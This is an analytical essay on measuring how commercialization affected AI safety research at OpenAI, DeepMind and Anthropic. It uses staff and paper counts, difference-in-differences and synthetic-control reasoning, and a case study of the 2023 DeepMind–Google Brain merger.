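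If the nonprofit had continued without investors and its expenses had kept growing by 80% a year, as they did in 2018, it would have needed about $3.1 billion a year from donors by 2025. More realistically, OpenAI would have stayed small, relied on outsiders' models, or found a wealthy owner. If it had stayed small, safety might have remained a healthy share of its research, but with perhaps a dozen people working on it and no GPT-3 to study.

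OpenAI's early years are therefore useful as a record of what it did before it took investors' money, but they aren't enough to estimate how much safety research it would be doing in 2026 if it had never commercialized. An analyst who assumes safety research would have stayed at its 2018 level will find that it grew enormously under commercialization, while one who extends the early growth rate can find a shortfall of almost any size.

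Differences in the models, as well as in funding, complicate the comparison. Researchers who had only images of digits and grid games couldn't test whether a chatbot hides its intentions or helps people build weapons, so more research on these topics today doesn't show that OpenAI's priorities improved. The early experiments also needed little computing power, so comparing the share of compute used for safety would mostly reflect the size of the models.

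### DeepMind before 2022 as a baseline

Money was much less of a constraint at DeepMind. In 2018 its staff costs alone were about nine times OpenAI's total expenses, and it lost £470 million, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*. Google's backing let DeepMind sustain a loss that few independent research institutes could survive.

For the same reason, DeepMind can't show what a lab does without commercial influence. All of its £40.2 million revenue in 2016 came from work for other parts of Alphabet, according to Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research*. By 2021, its revenue from other Alphabet companies was £1,365 million, 34 times as much. These payments within one corporate group show that Alphabet companies were paying for DeepMind's research, but they don't measure how much that research improved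 Google's products.

Still, DeepMind did change after 2022. In its accounts for that year, it said it specializes in "the research and application of cutting edge machine learning". In its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, it gave its specialty as "AI systems development". DeepMind before 2022 is therefore a reasonable baseline for the effect of having to build products quickly, if the claim is about a lab that a large company already owned. It's a poor baseline for the effect of having a commercial owner, because that would require data from before 2014, when DeepMind was a small start-up.

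Even the better comparison is limited by the small size of the early team, because a percentage change from those years may reflect one person's career move. If DeepMind had four safety researchers at the end of 2016, one resignation would have cut the team by a quarter, compared with about 5% for the larger team of around 2022.

### The departures that led to Anthropic

Resignations mattered most at OpenAI. Most of the people who left for Anthropic did so between December 2020 and January 2021, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. They included Tom Brown, the lead engineer of GPT-3, and Jack Clark, the policy director. All but one of Anthropic's publicly listed employees had worked at OpenAI. Anthropic raised $124 million, more than the nonprofit OpenAI had spent from 2016 to 2018.

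It is hard to say how much safety research OpenAI lost when Anthropic was founded. OpenAI's main alignment team had seven members at the time. In 2022, four of them were still at OpenAI and none was at Anthropic. By that measure, the team lost no one to Anthropic, although its leader, Christiano, left to work independently.

But the team was only part of OpenAI's safety work. Daniela Amodei had overseen the safety and policy teams, Dario Amodei had built several of the safety teams before becoming head of research, and Chris Olah had led interpretability. Most interpretability research at OpenAI stopped after Olah's group broke up. Some of the engineers who left also cared a lot about safety, though their job titles wouldn't show it.

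Whether interpretability research appears to have declined depends on whether we count OpenAI alone or all three labs. At OpenAI, it nearly disappeared within a year of the first product. But it became a specialty at Anthropic, which produced most of the interpretability papers that Delaney and colleagues found at the three labs. Across all three, the research continued under a new employer and probably grew.

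If people left OpenAI for Anthropic because they disliked OpenAI's commercial direction, some of Anthropic's safety research is a result of commercialization at OpenAI, and Anthropic can't serve as an unaffected comparison. Economists call this a spillover. Suppose two labs have 20 safety researchers each, and 5 move from the first to the second. The first now has 15 and the second 25, so comparing them would make the first lab's loss look like 10 researchers instead of 5, even though all 5 still do safety research.

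Treating all labs as one unit removes this error, but a similar one remains when researchers join from outside the labs. AI Impacts noted that by the end of 2016, several key researchers had moved from nonprofits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI. Such a move adds a safety researcher to the labs but removes one from elsewhere. It also inflates spending, because a lightly funded nonprofit researcher could cost roughly ten times as much at OpenAI. Part of the labs' early growth therefore came from hiring existing safety researchers at higher salaries.

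### Projecting an earlier trend

Projecting a lab's early growth forward would be more careful than comparing today with a single past year, but it requires at least two early estimates, and OpenAI's safety staff has only one from before the capped-profit company. The seven alignment researchers at the end of 2020 provide a second, but by then OpenAI had had investors for almost two years and a product for six months.

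The table shows how little we can conclude even from these two points. It extends the trend to March 2026, first by adding the same number of people each year and then by keeping the same percentage growth.

| Safety researchers at the end of 2016 | Projected, same number added each year | Projected, same percentage growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 15 | 216 |
| 1 | 15 | 88 |
| 1.5 | 14 | 52 |

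According to Mentat's summary of the Bloomberg column, OpenAI had about 200 safety staff that month. That is about 14 times the lowest straight-line projection but slightly below the highest figure in the table, and it probably uses a broader definition of safety work. Nearly all the difference in the last column comes from whether OpenAI had 0.5 or 1.5 researchers in 2016.

This kind of projection would be more useful for a later event. For example, with reliable monthly staff data from 2023 onward, an analyst could test whether safety hiring at OpenAI slowed after the October 2025 recapitalization. The result would be evidence about the effect of changing the ownership structure of a company that was already commercial.

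### A weighted mix of other organizations

Synthetic control uses a weighted mix of other organizations as the baseline instead of the lab's own trend. The analyst chooses weights that add up to 100% so that the mix matches the lab as closely as possible before the event. The difference between the lab and the mix after the event is the estimated effect.

In the best-known example, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010) built a synthetic California from other American states to study a tobacco-control program that California passed in 1988. Cigarette sales in the synthetic California closely matched those in the real one from 1970 until the program. By 2000, annual sales per person were about 26 packs lower in the real California.

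In the next example, an invented lab starts selling products after its third year. The numbers are safety papers.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lab | 4 | 6 | 8 | 18 |
| Organization A | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| Organization B | 6 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Half A, half B | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Organization C | 4 | 6 | 8 | 20 |

If A has weight w and B has weight 1 − w, the mix in any year is wA + (1 − w)B. The analyst picks the w that minimizes the squared gaps between the mix and the lab in the first three years. Here w = 0.5 gives a perfect match, and the lab ends up with 6 more papers than the mix. But organization C alone also matches perfectly, and the lab ends up with 2 fewer papers than C. Three years of data can't show which comparison is right.

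The study of California had 19 years of data and 38 other states to choose from. OpenAI operated for three full years before it created its capped-profit company. Few organizations did similar research, and most of those were tiny. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists two obvious candidates, MIRI and FHI, as closed in 2024, so a mix that relied on them would fall toward zero that year and make any surviving lab look good by comparison.

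The same source's staff figures would be unsuitable anyway. According to its own discussion, the growth analysis can give an organization the same size throughout, such as ten people in both 2015 and 2025. That is fine for a rough total, but synthetic control depends on how each organization changed.

Some mix of a safety nonprofit and a general AI institute would easily match any lab's safety share in a given year, since nearly everyone at the nonprofit works on safety and hardly anyone at the institute does. That match would be even less informative, because neither kind of organization trains frontier models or has to decide between safety and a product launch.

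Adding larger academic groups could improve the mix of comparison groups. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* credits Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, with leading 46 safety papers, slightly more than Google DeepMind. With yearly counts for many groups like Mila, synthetic control could support a claim that a lab published more or less than similar researchers elsewhere. The method would still depend on those groups responding to events such as ChatGPT's release much as a lab that had not commercialized would have, and universities may have responded differently.

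### A less commercial lab

DeepMind from 2019 to 2022 may be the best single comparison for OpenAI. Both labs were large, worked on similar problems and hired from the same small group of researchers. In those years, OpenAI took on investors and launched a product, while DeepMind stayed under the company that had bought it in 2014 and sold no model of its own to the public. If safety research had fallen at OpenAI but not at DeepMind, that would be some evidence that investors or products were responsible.

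Comparing OpenAI with DeepMind before 2022 would give imperfect evidence. Jan Leike, who worked on human preferences and the grid games at DeepMind, moved to OpenAI around the start of 2021 to lead its alignment team. His move brought safety expertise into OpenAI, whereas Anthropic's founding drew it away. DeepMind also already had a commercial parent, so the comparison could show only the effect of becoming more commercial. If Google's managers changed DeepMind's priorities before 2022 in response to OpenAI's products, the comparison would understate that effect.

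Anthropic had no product in 2021 and 2022, but it had investors, and many of its first employees came from OpenAI, the lab it would be compared with. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has no product either, but it also depends on investors, and it started in 2024, so it has no history from before ChatGPT.

A better baseline would be a lab that trains frontier models without selling them or answering to anyone who expects a return. None of the three labs found a way to fund that. Training was so expensive that OpenAI stopped relying on donations within about three years, and Google covered DeepMind's losses. A lab without commercial backing would probably be too small to compare with them, unless a government or an unusually generous donor paid for its computing power.

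## How much of the change is growth of the whole field?

University researchers also study AI safety, and most of them have no product to sell. If their output grew as fast as the labs' did, the labs may simply have followed a general trend. To find out, an analyst needs to measure the whole field's growth and subtract it from the labs'.

### Papers across the field

The broadest measure comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks published research. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022. Output grew by 315% over those years, but safety made up only about 2% of all AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* covers 2018 to 2023 and counts about 45,000 articles. It finds that output grew by 312% and that safety's share was again about 2%. Both growth figures work out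 to about 33% a year. ETO saw an especially big jump in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release.

Safety research probably grew faster than AI research as a whole. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that AI research "more than doubled" from 2017 to 2022. If it grew 2.2-fold while safety research grew 4.15-fold, safety's share nearly doubled. That share looks steady at 2%, but the figure may be an average over the whole period, which would hide the rise.

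ETO's definition is very wide. Its *How we define AI safety tools* includes any research on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. That covers explainability, self-driving cars that might kill people, and bias in credit scoring, but usually not privacy or public policy. Staff labeled some articles by hand, and ETO used them to choose keyword rules and similar shortcuts that were right at least 74% of the time. ETO then used these rules to label a much larger set of articles and trained a classifier on that set to sort the rest, and it calls the results estimates.

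A narrower definition gives much faster growth. The 2026 count of papers at three machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), in which the labs' ranking depended heavily on the authorship rule, also includes yearly totals for the field. It lists papers on fairness and on false statements by chatbots in separate categories.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
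| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 2019 count of nine papers is too small for the growth since then to mean much, but the count rose more than 15-fold from 2022 to 2025, from 48 to 744. Some of that rise may be due to changes in vocabulary, since the language model that sorted the papers may identify safety research more easily when it is written in today's terms.

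Most of the new papers came from outside the established safety organizations. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to an organization or funder on the researchers' list, which includes the labs. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the researchers could get had such a link, or 16%. The number of linked papers grew 30-fold, but about 85% of the total increase came from papers without a link. The researchers estimate that they missed around 10% of the links to organizations, far too few to explain the drop in share.

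A third collection, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, has close to 4,000 papers. Its creator began with about 350, gathered some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had Claude pick out those that were clearly about safety. The creator warns that papers from 2020 and 2021 are especially likely to be missing, so the collection can't measure growth. The creator also thinks that most of the papers aren't substantive and that academics wrote many of them to advance their careers, though this is a newcomer's impression. If that's right, a lab that publishes a few useful papers could seem to be falling behind a field that publishes many weak ones.

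### People across the field

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents were doing technical safety research in 2025, and another 500 were doing other safety work such as policy and advocacy. Its author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The technical list has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. These 85 people are 14% of the 620 at active organizations.

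One reader was surprised that the lab count showed so few people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. The author replied that the count covered only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, was based partly on what the labs had published, and might be too low. The policy list includes 10 people each at OpenAI and DeepMind but omits Anthropic. A reader had already complained that including some frontier labs but not others made little sense.

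These choices greatly affect the labs' share of the field. Olson's rough estimate in Bloomberg implies about 370 safety staff at the three labs. If that number replaced the 85, the technical field would have about 905 people, and 41% of them would work at the three labs. Olson probably counted more kinds of job, so the true share under a consistent definition is likely to be between the share based on 85 staff and 41%.

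One reader pointed out that the estimate covers only people at organizations that call themselves safety organizations, which leaves out many academics. The estimate also assumes that organizations never change size, so it can't show whether the labs grew faster than the rest of the field.

### Difference-in-differences, step by step

Economists often use difference-in-differences to separate the effect of an event from a general trend. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) explains the method with American states that expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. If the insured share of the population rose by 8 percentage points in those states and by 3 points in the others, the estimated effect is 5 points.

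For the labs, the analyst would count safety papers at the labs and at universities, before and after commercialization. The universities' change is the estimate of what would have happened at the labs anyway. Subtracting it gives the effect:

effect = (labs after − labs before) − (universities after − universities before).

The method requires parallel trends, meaning that without commercialization the labs' output would have changed in the same way as the universities'. The two groups can start at different levels. The method also requires that commercialization had no effect before it happened and no effect on the universities.

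The figures in this example are invented.

| | Safety papers before | Safety papers after | Difference | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labs | 20 | 50 | +30 | 2.5 |
| Universities | 100 | 260 | +160 | 2.6 |

The labs went from publishing 20 papers to publishing 50. If they had grown at the universities' rate, they would have reached 52 (20 × 2.6), so they fell about 4% behind the field.

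The formula above uses differences instead of ratios and gives 30 − 160 = −130. This assumes the labs should have added 160 papers and reached 180, which is absurd for a group that started with 20. Using averages per institution avoids this problem but can reverse the result. If the papers came from 2 labs and 20 universities, the average lab gained 15 papers (from 10 to 25) and the average university gained 8 (from 5 to 13), so commercialization now seems to have added 7 papers per lab.

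So the same counts show a loss of 130 papers, a gain of 7 per lab, or a drop of 4%. The analyst has to decide whether the labs would otherwise have added the same number of papers as the universities or grown by the same percentage. These assumptions conflict here, because 160% growth at the labs would have added only 32 papers. Equal percentage growth is more plausible for groups of such different sizes.

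Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, worked out when the choice between differences and ratios doesn't matter. In essence, either the event must have hit institutions as if at random, or the distribution of outcomes in each group must have been one that would have stayed the same over time without the event, or the institutions must be a mixture of these two kinds. None of these conditions is likely to hold for AI labs, because founders and investors chose which labs would sell products, and safety research was growing nearly everywhere. An analyst should therefore choose between differences and ratios before seeing the results and give a reason for the choice.

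The 4% slip could also be due to chance. If papers arrive independently, its 95% confidence interval runs from 45% behind the universities to 70% ahead. With counts this small, only very large effects are detectable.

### Were the trends parallel before?

Analysts usually check parallel trends by looking at earlier years. If labs and universities moved together before commercialization, it is easier to believe that they would have continued to without it.

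In 2020, the number of technical safety papers fell in the database of 17 safety-focused organizations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, but rose from 9 to 26 at the three conferences. The definitions differ and the numbers are small, but the field and its established organizations seem to have been moving in different directions at least two years before ChatGPT.

Percentage growth would also be expected to differ between the labs and universities because they started with different numbers of safety researchers. Anthropic had safety researchers from its first day, and OpenAI and DeepMind had small safety teams by 2016. Most university departments had hardly anyone in the subject, and a group that starts near zero can grow tenfold by hiring a few people.

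To see how much an earlier difference in growth could matter, suppose that in the period before the invented example, lab papers went from 10 to 20 and university papers from 80 to 100. The labs' growth factor was 1.6 times the universities' (2.0 against 1.25). If that ratio had continued, the labs would have reached 83 papers without commercialization. Their actual 50 would be 40% below the expected number, instead of 4% below. But fast growth from a small base often slows down, so assuming that the ratio would have continued may also be a mistake.

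Roth and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to assume that the trends diverged no more after the event than before it. In this example, the analyst would allow a factor of 1.6 in either direction. The effect could then be anything from a 40% loss to a 54% gain, before accounting for chance. This range is not very informative, but reporting it is more honest than reporting only a 4% decline.

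Parallel trends in the past also wouldn't prove that commercialization caused a later divergence. Roth and colleagues repeat an example from Kahn-Lang and Lang, in which boys and girls grow in height at about the same pace until around age 13, when boys pull ahead. Boys have bar mitzvahs at about that age, but the ceremony doesn't cause the difference in height. Safety research at labs and universities could likewise have followed the same trend until 2022 and then diverged because language models had become good enough for many more academics to study.

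With so few papers, a test of whether the two groups had different trends before commercialization would often miss a real difference. Roth and colleagues give a simple case in which commercialization has no effect but the groups were already diverging at a steady rate. If the test has only a 50% chance of detecting that divergence, the main analysis has about a 50% chance of reporting an effect that isn't there.

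The small number of labs is another problem, because the usual margins of error assume many affected groups. An analyst could instead treat each university in turn as if it had commercialized, and check how often the result is as extreme as a real lab's. But Strauss and colleagues collected papers from only six universities. In a comparison of one lab with six universities, the lab would have the most extreme result by chance one time in seven. The analyst would need at least 19 universities to reduce that chance to one in twenty.

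Comparing one lab with another can mislead because the labs commercialized at different times. Suppose selling products adds 2 safety papers in a lab's first year of sales and 8 in its second, and nothing else changes. In the year one lab starts selling, it gains 2 papers, while a lab that started a year earlier gains 6. Subtracting the second gain from the first gives an estimated effect of −4 papers, although commercialization increased safety research at both labs. Roth and colleagues warn that a standard regression can include such "forbidden" comparisons without the analyst noticing.

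### How the labs changed the universities

Even with parallel trends, the comparison fails if the labs' commercialization changed what universities did. These spillovers are probably large. ChatGPT turned OpenAI's commercial research into a mass product and drew researchers everywhere into studying language models. The number of articles on these models grew by 886% from 2019 to 2024, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. For example, a university could not have published a paper on how to trick ChatGPT into giving dangerous advice if the product did not exist.

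Whether this counts as a spillover depends on the lab. For OpenAI it does, because academic interest in ChatGPT resulted from OpenAI's own decision to sell. Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't release ChatGPT, so for them its release was more like an outside event that affected labs and universities alike, which difference-in-differences can account for. But if the question is how commercialization affected all three labs together, the interest their products created counts as a spillover.

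In the invented example, the universities ended with 260 papers. If they would have published only 200 without the labs' products, the labs' expected total falls from 52 to 40, and their actual total of 50 is 25% higher than expected. If just 10 of the 260 university papers exist because of the labs, the 4% shortfall disappears, and if more than 10 do, it becomes a gain.

Labs also influence universities by funding outside researchers and giving some of them access to models. But *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of AI papers with industry funding has fallen slightly since 2020. Other researchers engaged more with industry-funded work over the same years, so the labs' influence may come more through ideas than through grants. The study covers all of AI, and the pattern in safety research could be different.

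Joint papers between companies and universities seem to be a smaller problem. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that these papers had increased considerably since around 2010 at the leading conferences it examined. Microsoft Research Asia led the companies with 612 joint papers, compared with 57 for Google, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was in the top ten. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between universities and the companies they studied, but noted that academics constantly move to corporate labs and back.

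Hiring from universities biases the comparison in the labs' favor. Suppose the labs in the example hired five professors who each wrote two safety papers a year. Without those hires, the labs would have gone from 20 papers to 40 and the universities from 100 to 270, so the labs would have fallen 26% relative to the universities instead of 4%. Hiring does increase safety research at the labs, so it belongs in an estimate of the effect on them. But the comparison would count each move twice, as a gain for the labs and a loss for the universities, just as it would for researchers who left OpenAI for Anthropic.

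### Which way the bias probably runs

With spillovers, the difference-in-differences estimate is roughly the effect on the labs minus the effect on the universities. It understates the effect on the labs if the two effects have the same sign and overstates it if they have opposite signs. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) derives this result for neighboring places, but the arithmetic is the same for labs and universities. If commercialization reduced safety research at the labs and increased it at universities, the estimate would overstate the reduction at the labs.

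The labs have probably increased safety research at universities on balance. By public estimates they have at most a few hundred safety staff, many of whom never worked at a university, so their hiring can have reduced academic output only by a limited amount. The interest that ChatGPT created was not limited by the number of lab staff, and the number of safety papers at the three conferences more than tripled from 2023 to 2024. Labs may also have become more secretive, while universities still publish nearly everything. Both effects would make the labs look worse than they are in a comparison with universities.

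A biased estimate can still be useful if the direction of the bias is clear. *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (2025) lists recent economic studies that treat such an estimate as a lower bound. If the same reasoning applies here, an estimated 4% drop would mean that commercialization reduced the labs' safety papers by at most 4%, and may have increased them. That bound still depends on the assumption of parallel trends, so I wouldn't rely on it heavily.

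### What the existing counts can show

No published source gives yearly counts of safety papers from before 2020 for both labs and universities under one definition. The available counts do allow a rougher estimate of how many papers the three labs would have added from 2023 to 2024 if their output had grown only as fast as that of some wider group. The lab figures come from the Future of Life Institute. The responsible AI figures come from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), a yearly survey of AI by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), and cover subjects such as fairness and privacy as well as safety.

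| Group | 2023 | 2024 | Growth | Papers the labs would have added at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety papers from the three labs | 22 | 34 | 55% | 12 (actual) |
| Responsible AI papers at leading conferences | 992 | 1,278 | 29% | 6 |
| All papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 6,619 | 8,905 | 35% | 8 |
| Safety papers at the same three conferences | 101 | 370 | 266% | 59 |

Growth in responsible AI research would account for about half of the labs' increase. Growth in safety research at the three conferences would account for almost five times the labs' increase, so by that standard the labs fell far behind. The conference count is the better comparison because its subject is closer to that of the Future of Life Institute's count, but it includes some of the labs' own papers.

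The comparison also depends on timing, since papers reach a conference some months after they are written. Comparing the labs' growth from 2023 to 2024 with the conferences' growth from 2024 to 2025, when safety papers doubled, puts the labs 23% behind instead of 58%. The delay is probably shorter than a year, so the gap is likely to be between these two figures.

All these figures come from after ChatGPT's release, so they don't measure the effect of commercialization. Better data may not be available soon. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the standardized data needed to track progress over time in fairness, privacy and explainability doesn't exist.

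### Better comparison groups

The collection by Strauss and colleagues is the best starting point, because it applies the same definition of safety research to companies and universities and includes almost three years of papers from before ChatGPT. An analyst would first have to remove OpenAI's and Anthropic's blog posts. In the collection, the number of generative AI papers from Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington fell notably from 2023 to 2024, even though the three conferences accepted 35% more papers that year. If the database was slow to add recent university papers, the labs would look better than they should.

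The result also depends on which universities the labs are compared with. ETO's *AI safety* page shows that from 2019 to 2024, safety articles with an American author grew by 66%, while those with a Chinese author grew by 365%. If a lab's output grew to 2.5 times its 2019 level over those years, it would have risen 51% relative to the American total and fallen 46% relative to the Chinese one. American universities are closer to the labs in subject and language, but they also have more contact with the labs and so are more exposed to spillovers.

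A fixed list of university groups that already studied safety before 2022 would exclude the newcomers whom ChatGPT drew into the subject. The analyst could then divide the list into groups with lab funding, special model access or former members at the labs, and groups with none of these. If the connected groups grew much faster, the difference would give some idea of the size of the spillovers. *Three's a crowd* (2026) sets out a similar approach, but that approach requires a group that the event didn't affect even indirectly, which is hard to find among machine-learning departments after ChatGPT.

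Companies that do AI research but don't sell chatbots are another possible comparison group. Robert Bosch, which makes car parts, published 93 safety articles from 2019 to 2024 by ETO's count. It was a commercial company throughout, so comparing it with the labs could show whether becoming commercial changed the labs' output beyond any trend already present in commercial research. Much of Bosch's work is probably about self-driving cars, which makes it less exposed to ChatGPT but also less like the labs. If the labs fell behind both Bosch and the university groups, a surge of academic interest in chatbots would be a less convincing explanation for the gap.

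## What does the 2023 merger of DeepMind and Google Brain show?

OpenAI's first investors and its first product arrived within fifteen months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. The merger of DeepMind and Google Brain looks like a cleaner test. It has an exact date, April 20, 2023. Google, which had owned DeepMind for nine years, remained the owner, and Demis Hassabis continued to run the lab. But the lab's job changed. DeepMind had sold no model of its own to the public before the merger, and the merged lab had to build the Gemini models for Google's products.

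If safety research at the lab changed soon after the merger, the new product duties are a plausible cause. But the change could also have come from the merger suddenly making the lab much larger, or from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT less than five months earlier.

### A research lab gets a product to build

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told employees that Hassabis would lead the development of the company's most capable general AI systems, which would help power its next products. According to *Google DeepMind* (Pichai and Hassabis), Jeff Dean became Google's chief scientist, and his first project would be a series of powerful models that could handle more than text. In a separate note to staff, *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) called for "greater speed" and simpler decision-making. He also added a vice president of product to the leadership team and created a Scientific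 Board to oversee research.

Both notes promised to develop AI safely and responsibly, but neither announced a new safety body. Google's existing research on responsible AI stayed in Google Research, a division outside the merged lab.

*DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* advertised jobs on two safety teams in 2022, before the merger. The Alignment team studied how to stop an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. Scalable Alignment worked on getting systems to do what people want when people have trouble judging the results. In February 2024 the merged lab reorganized its safety work and set up a larger organization, AI Safety and Alignment, under the Berkeley computer scientist Anca Dragan, according to WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024). By that August it included Gemini Safety, a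 team that trained the current Gemini models to behave safely.

The merged lab also published a Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. It names levels of dangerous capability and requires a response plan when tests suggest that a model is close to one. A small safety team led the work on the framework, which applies to all of Google. One reader objected that a promise to make a plan is not much of a safety strategy, and the team acknowledged that the framework contained no commitments. Still, it gave the team some influence over products that DeepMind had not controlled before the merger.

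### Did the safety team grow?

The best staff figures come from the lab's main team for catastrophic risks. In August 2024, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* reported that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024. Together, that is 90% growth in about 20 months, or nearly 50% a year. The team had 30 to 50 people by then. It used the same definition for both growth figures, so the expansion of the lab around it shouldn't have inflated them.

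The team had also been growing before the merger. DeepMind probably had three or four technical safety researchers at the end of 2016, and the later figures imply that it had 16 to 26 at the start of 2023. That is growth of 26% to 43% a year over six years. Its 39% growth in 2023 is within that range, and only the growth in 2024 was clearly faster. The 2016 estimate is rough, but there is no sign in these figures that the merger interrupted the team's growth.

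It is less clear whether the safety team grew faster than the rest of the lab. Zeki Data, a company that tracks AI staff through public information, estimates that Google DeepMind's research and engineering staff grew by about 27% a year (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). At that rate, the technical staff would have grown by 49% in 20 months, and the safety team's share of it would have risen by a little over a quarter.

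That calculation assumes that Zeki counted Google Brain's staff in every year. If it added them only from the merger onward, the lab's technical staff must have jumped in 2023, and the safety team's share could have fallen that year even as the team grew. Zeki also found that the lab hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, when the merger took place, compared with about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Some of the 12 may have been existing Brain employees counted as hires because of the merger.

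There is no comparable figure after August 2024. The team's next long summary, Shah and Farquhar's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, doesn't give a headcount. It attributes work on the Frontier Safety Framework to "a huge number of teams across Google", whereas the safety team had done much of that work in 2024. Counting only the safety team would therefore miss more of the work now than it did then.

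A lab can also lose safety staff because of its products. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on the safety team, resigned in June 2026 over a deal that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). One resignation has little effect on a team of this size, but this one would not have happened at a lab with no product to sell.

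### From long-term problems to Gemini

The team's work moved closer to Google's products, though most of the change came well after the merger. In August 2024 its three main priorities were interpretability, testing for dangerous capabilities, and amplified oversight, which tries to help people judge answers they couldn't check alone. By July 2026, according to Shah and Farquhar, the team focused more on "landing things in production".

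The team used to avoid work that was a current priority for Gemini, because such work took a lot of effort and today's models seemed a poor guide to future dangers. Its Deep Alignment group now chooses projects whose results should carry over to later systems, and works with the Gemini teams to put those results into use. Shah and Farquhar justify this by saying that current models probably resemble the ones that could soon speed up AI research, so progress on aligning current models has a good chance of transferring.

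In 2024, a team member explained when such a change would make sense. Asked why the team didn't concentrate on practical defenses, the member guessed that working only on them would slow the team's research about tenfold, and said they shouldn't be the main work "at least while models are still not that capable". Models then became much more capable. This explanation is more believable than one given afterwards because it came two years before the change. Still, the change also looks like what one would expect from a research team inside a product company, and commercial pressure could have pushed in the same direction.

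The merger made some of this work possible. The team helped add probes to Gemini to detect misuse. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Installing probes was complicated because they affect many parts of the system that runs the model. A lab without a widely used model could study probes but couldn't use them to protect millions of users. *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is hiring for Applied Interpretability* advertised jobs on a new subteam that also aimed to make models safer in production.

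Practical work of this kind produces few papers. In 2024 the team member explained that Google DeepMind usually didn't publish on safety practice, mainly because turning existing research into a working safeguard is operational work that doesn't suit a paper. Two years later, most of the team's work on safeguards was still unpublished, as were its recent experiments on debate. The Future of Life Institute's count of the lab's safety papers was flat or slightly down from 2023 to 2025, but that could easily happen while the team was growing.

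### A bigger lab with the same name

Paper counts can also change without any change in what researchers do. Delaney and colleagues left out Google Brain until the merger, so comparing the 15 months of their collection before April 2023 with the 16 months from then on would mean comparing a smaller organization with a larger one. Leaving Brain out was reasonable for their purpose, which was to see what topics the labs worked on, but a before-and-after comparison would also need Google Brain's earlier papers.

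Adding them carelessly can create the opposite error. In the next invented example, DeepMind published 10 safety papers in the year before the merger, while Google Brain published 6 on safety and 9 on fairness. In the year after, the merged lab published 18 on safety and 10 on fairness.

| What the analyst counts | Year before | Year after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind's safety papers before, the merged lab's after | 10 | 18 | +80% |
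| Both labs' safety and fairness papers before, only safety after | 25 | 18 | −28% |
| Both labs' safety papers in both years | 16 | 18 | +13% |
| Both labs' safety and fairness papers in both years | 25 | 28 | +12% |

The first row counts the arrival of Brain's researchers as growth. The second corrects this but drops the fairness papers halfway through. Only the last two rows count the same groups and the same kinds of paper throughout, and they show almost the same modest increase.

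The boundary also affects the safety share. Suppose DeepMind's 10 safety papers were among 200 papers, and Brain's 6 were among 300. DeepMind's safety share would be 5%, and the combined lab's would be 16 out of 500, or 3.2%. Even if nobody changed what they worked on, the merger would raise the lab's count of safety papers by 60% and cut its safety share by more than a third.

An analyst could build a consistent series by starting with the published list and code from Delaney and colleagues. The analyst would search January 2022 to March 2023 again, using the same title terms, for papers whose first author worked at Google Brain, and would also read Google's research posts from those months. A paper that DeepMind and Brain wrote together should count once.

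Some affiliations would need checking, because Brain belonged to Google Research and an author might list either name, or just "Google". The author's other papers and professional profile would often show where they worked, and the analyst could publish the doubtful cases separately to show how much they affect the results. Fairness papers should form a second series, because Delaney and colleagues' definition would leave most of them out. Extending both series back several years would show whether output was already rising. It would also include work such as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which had three Brain authors and none from DeepMind.

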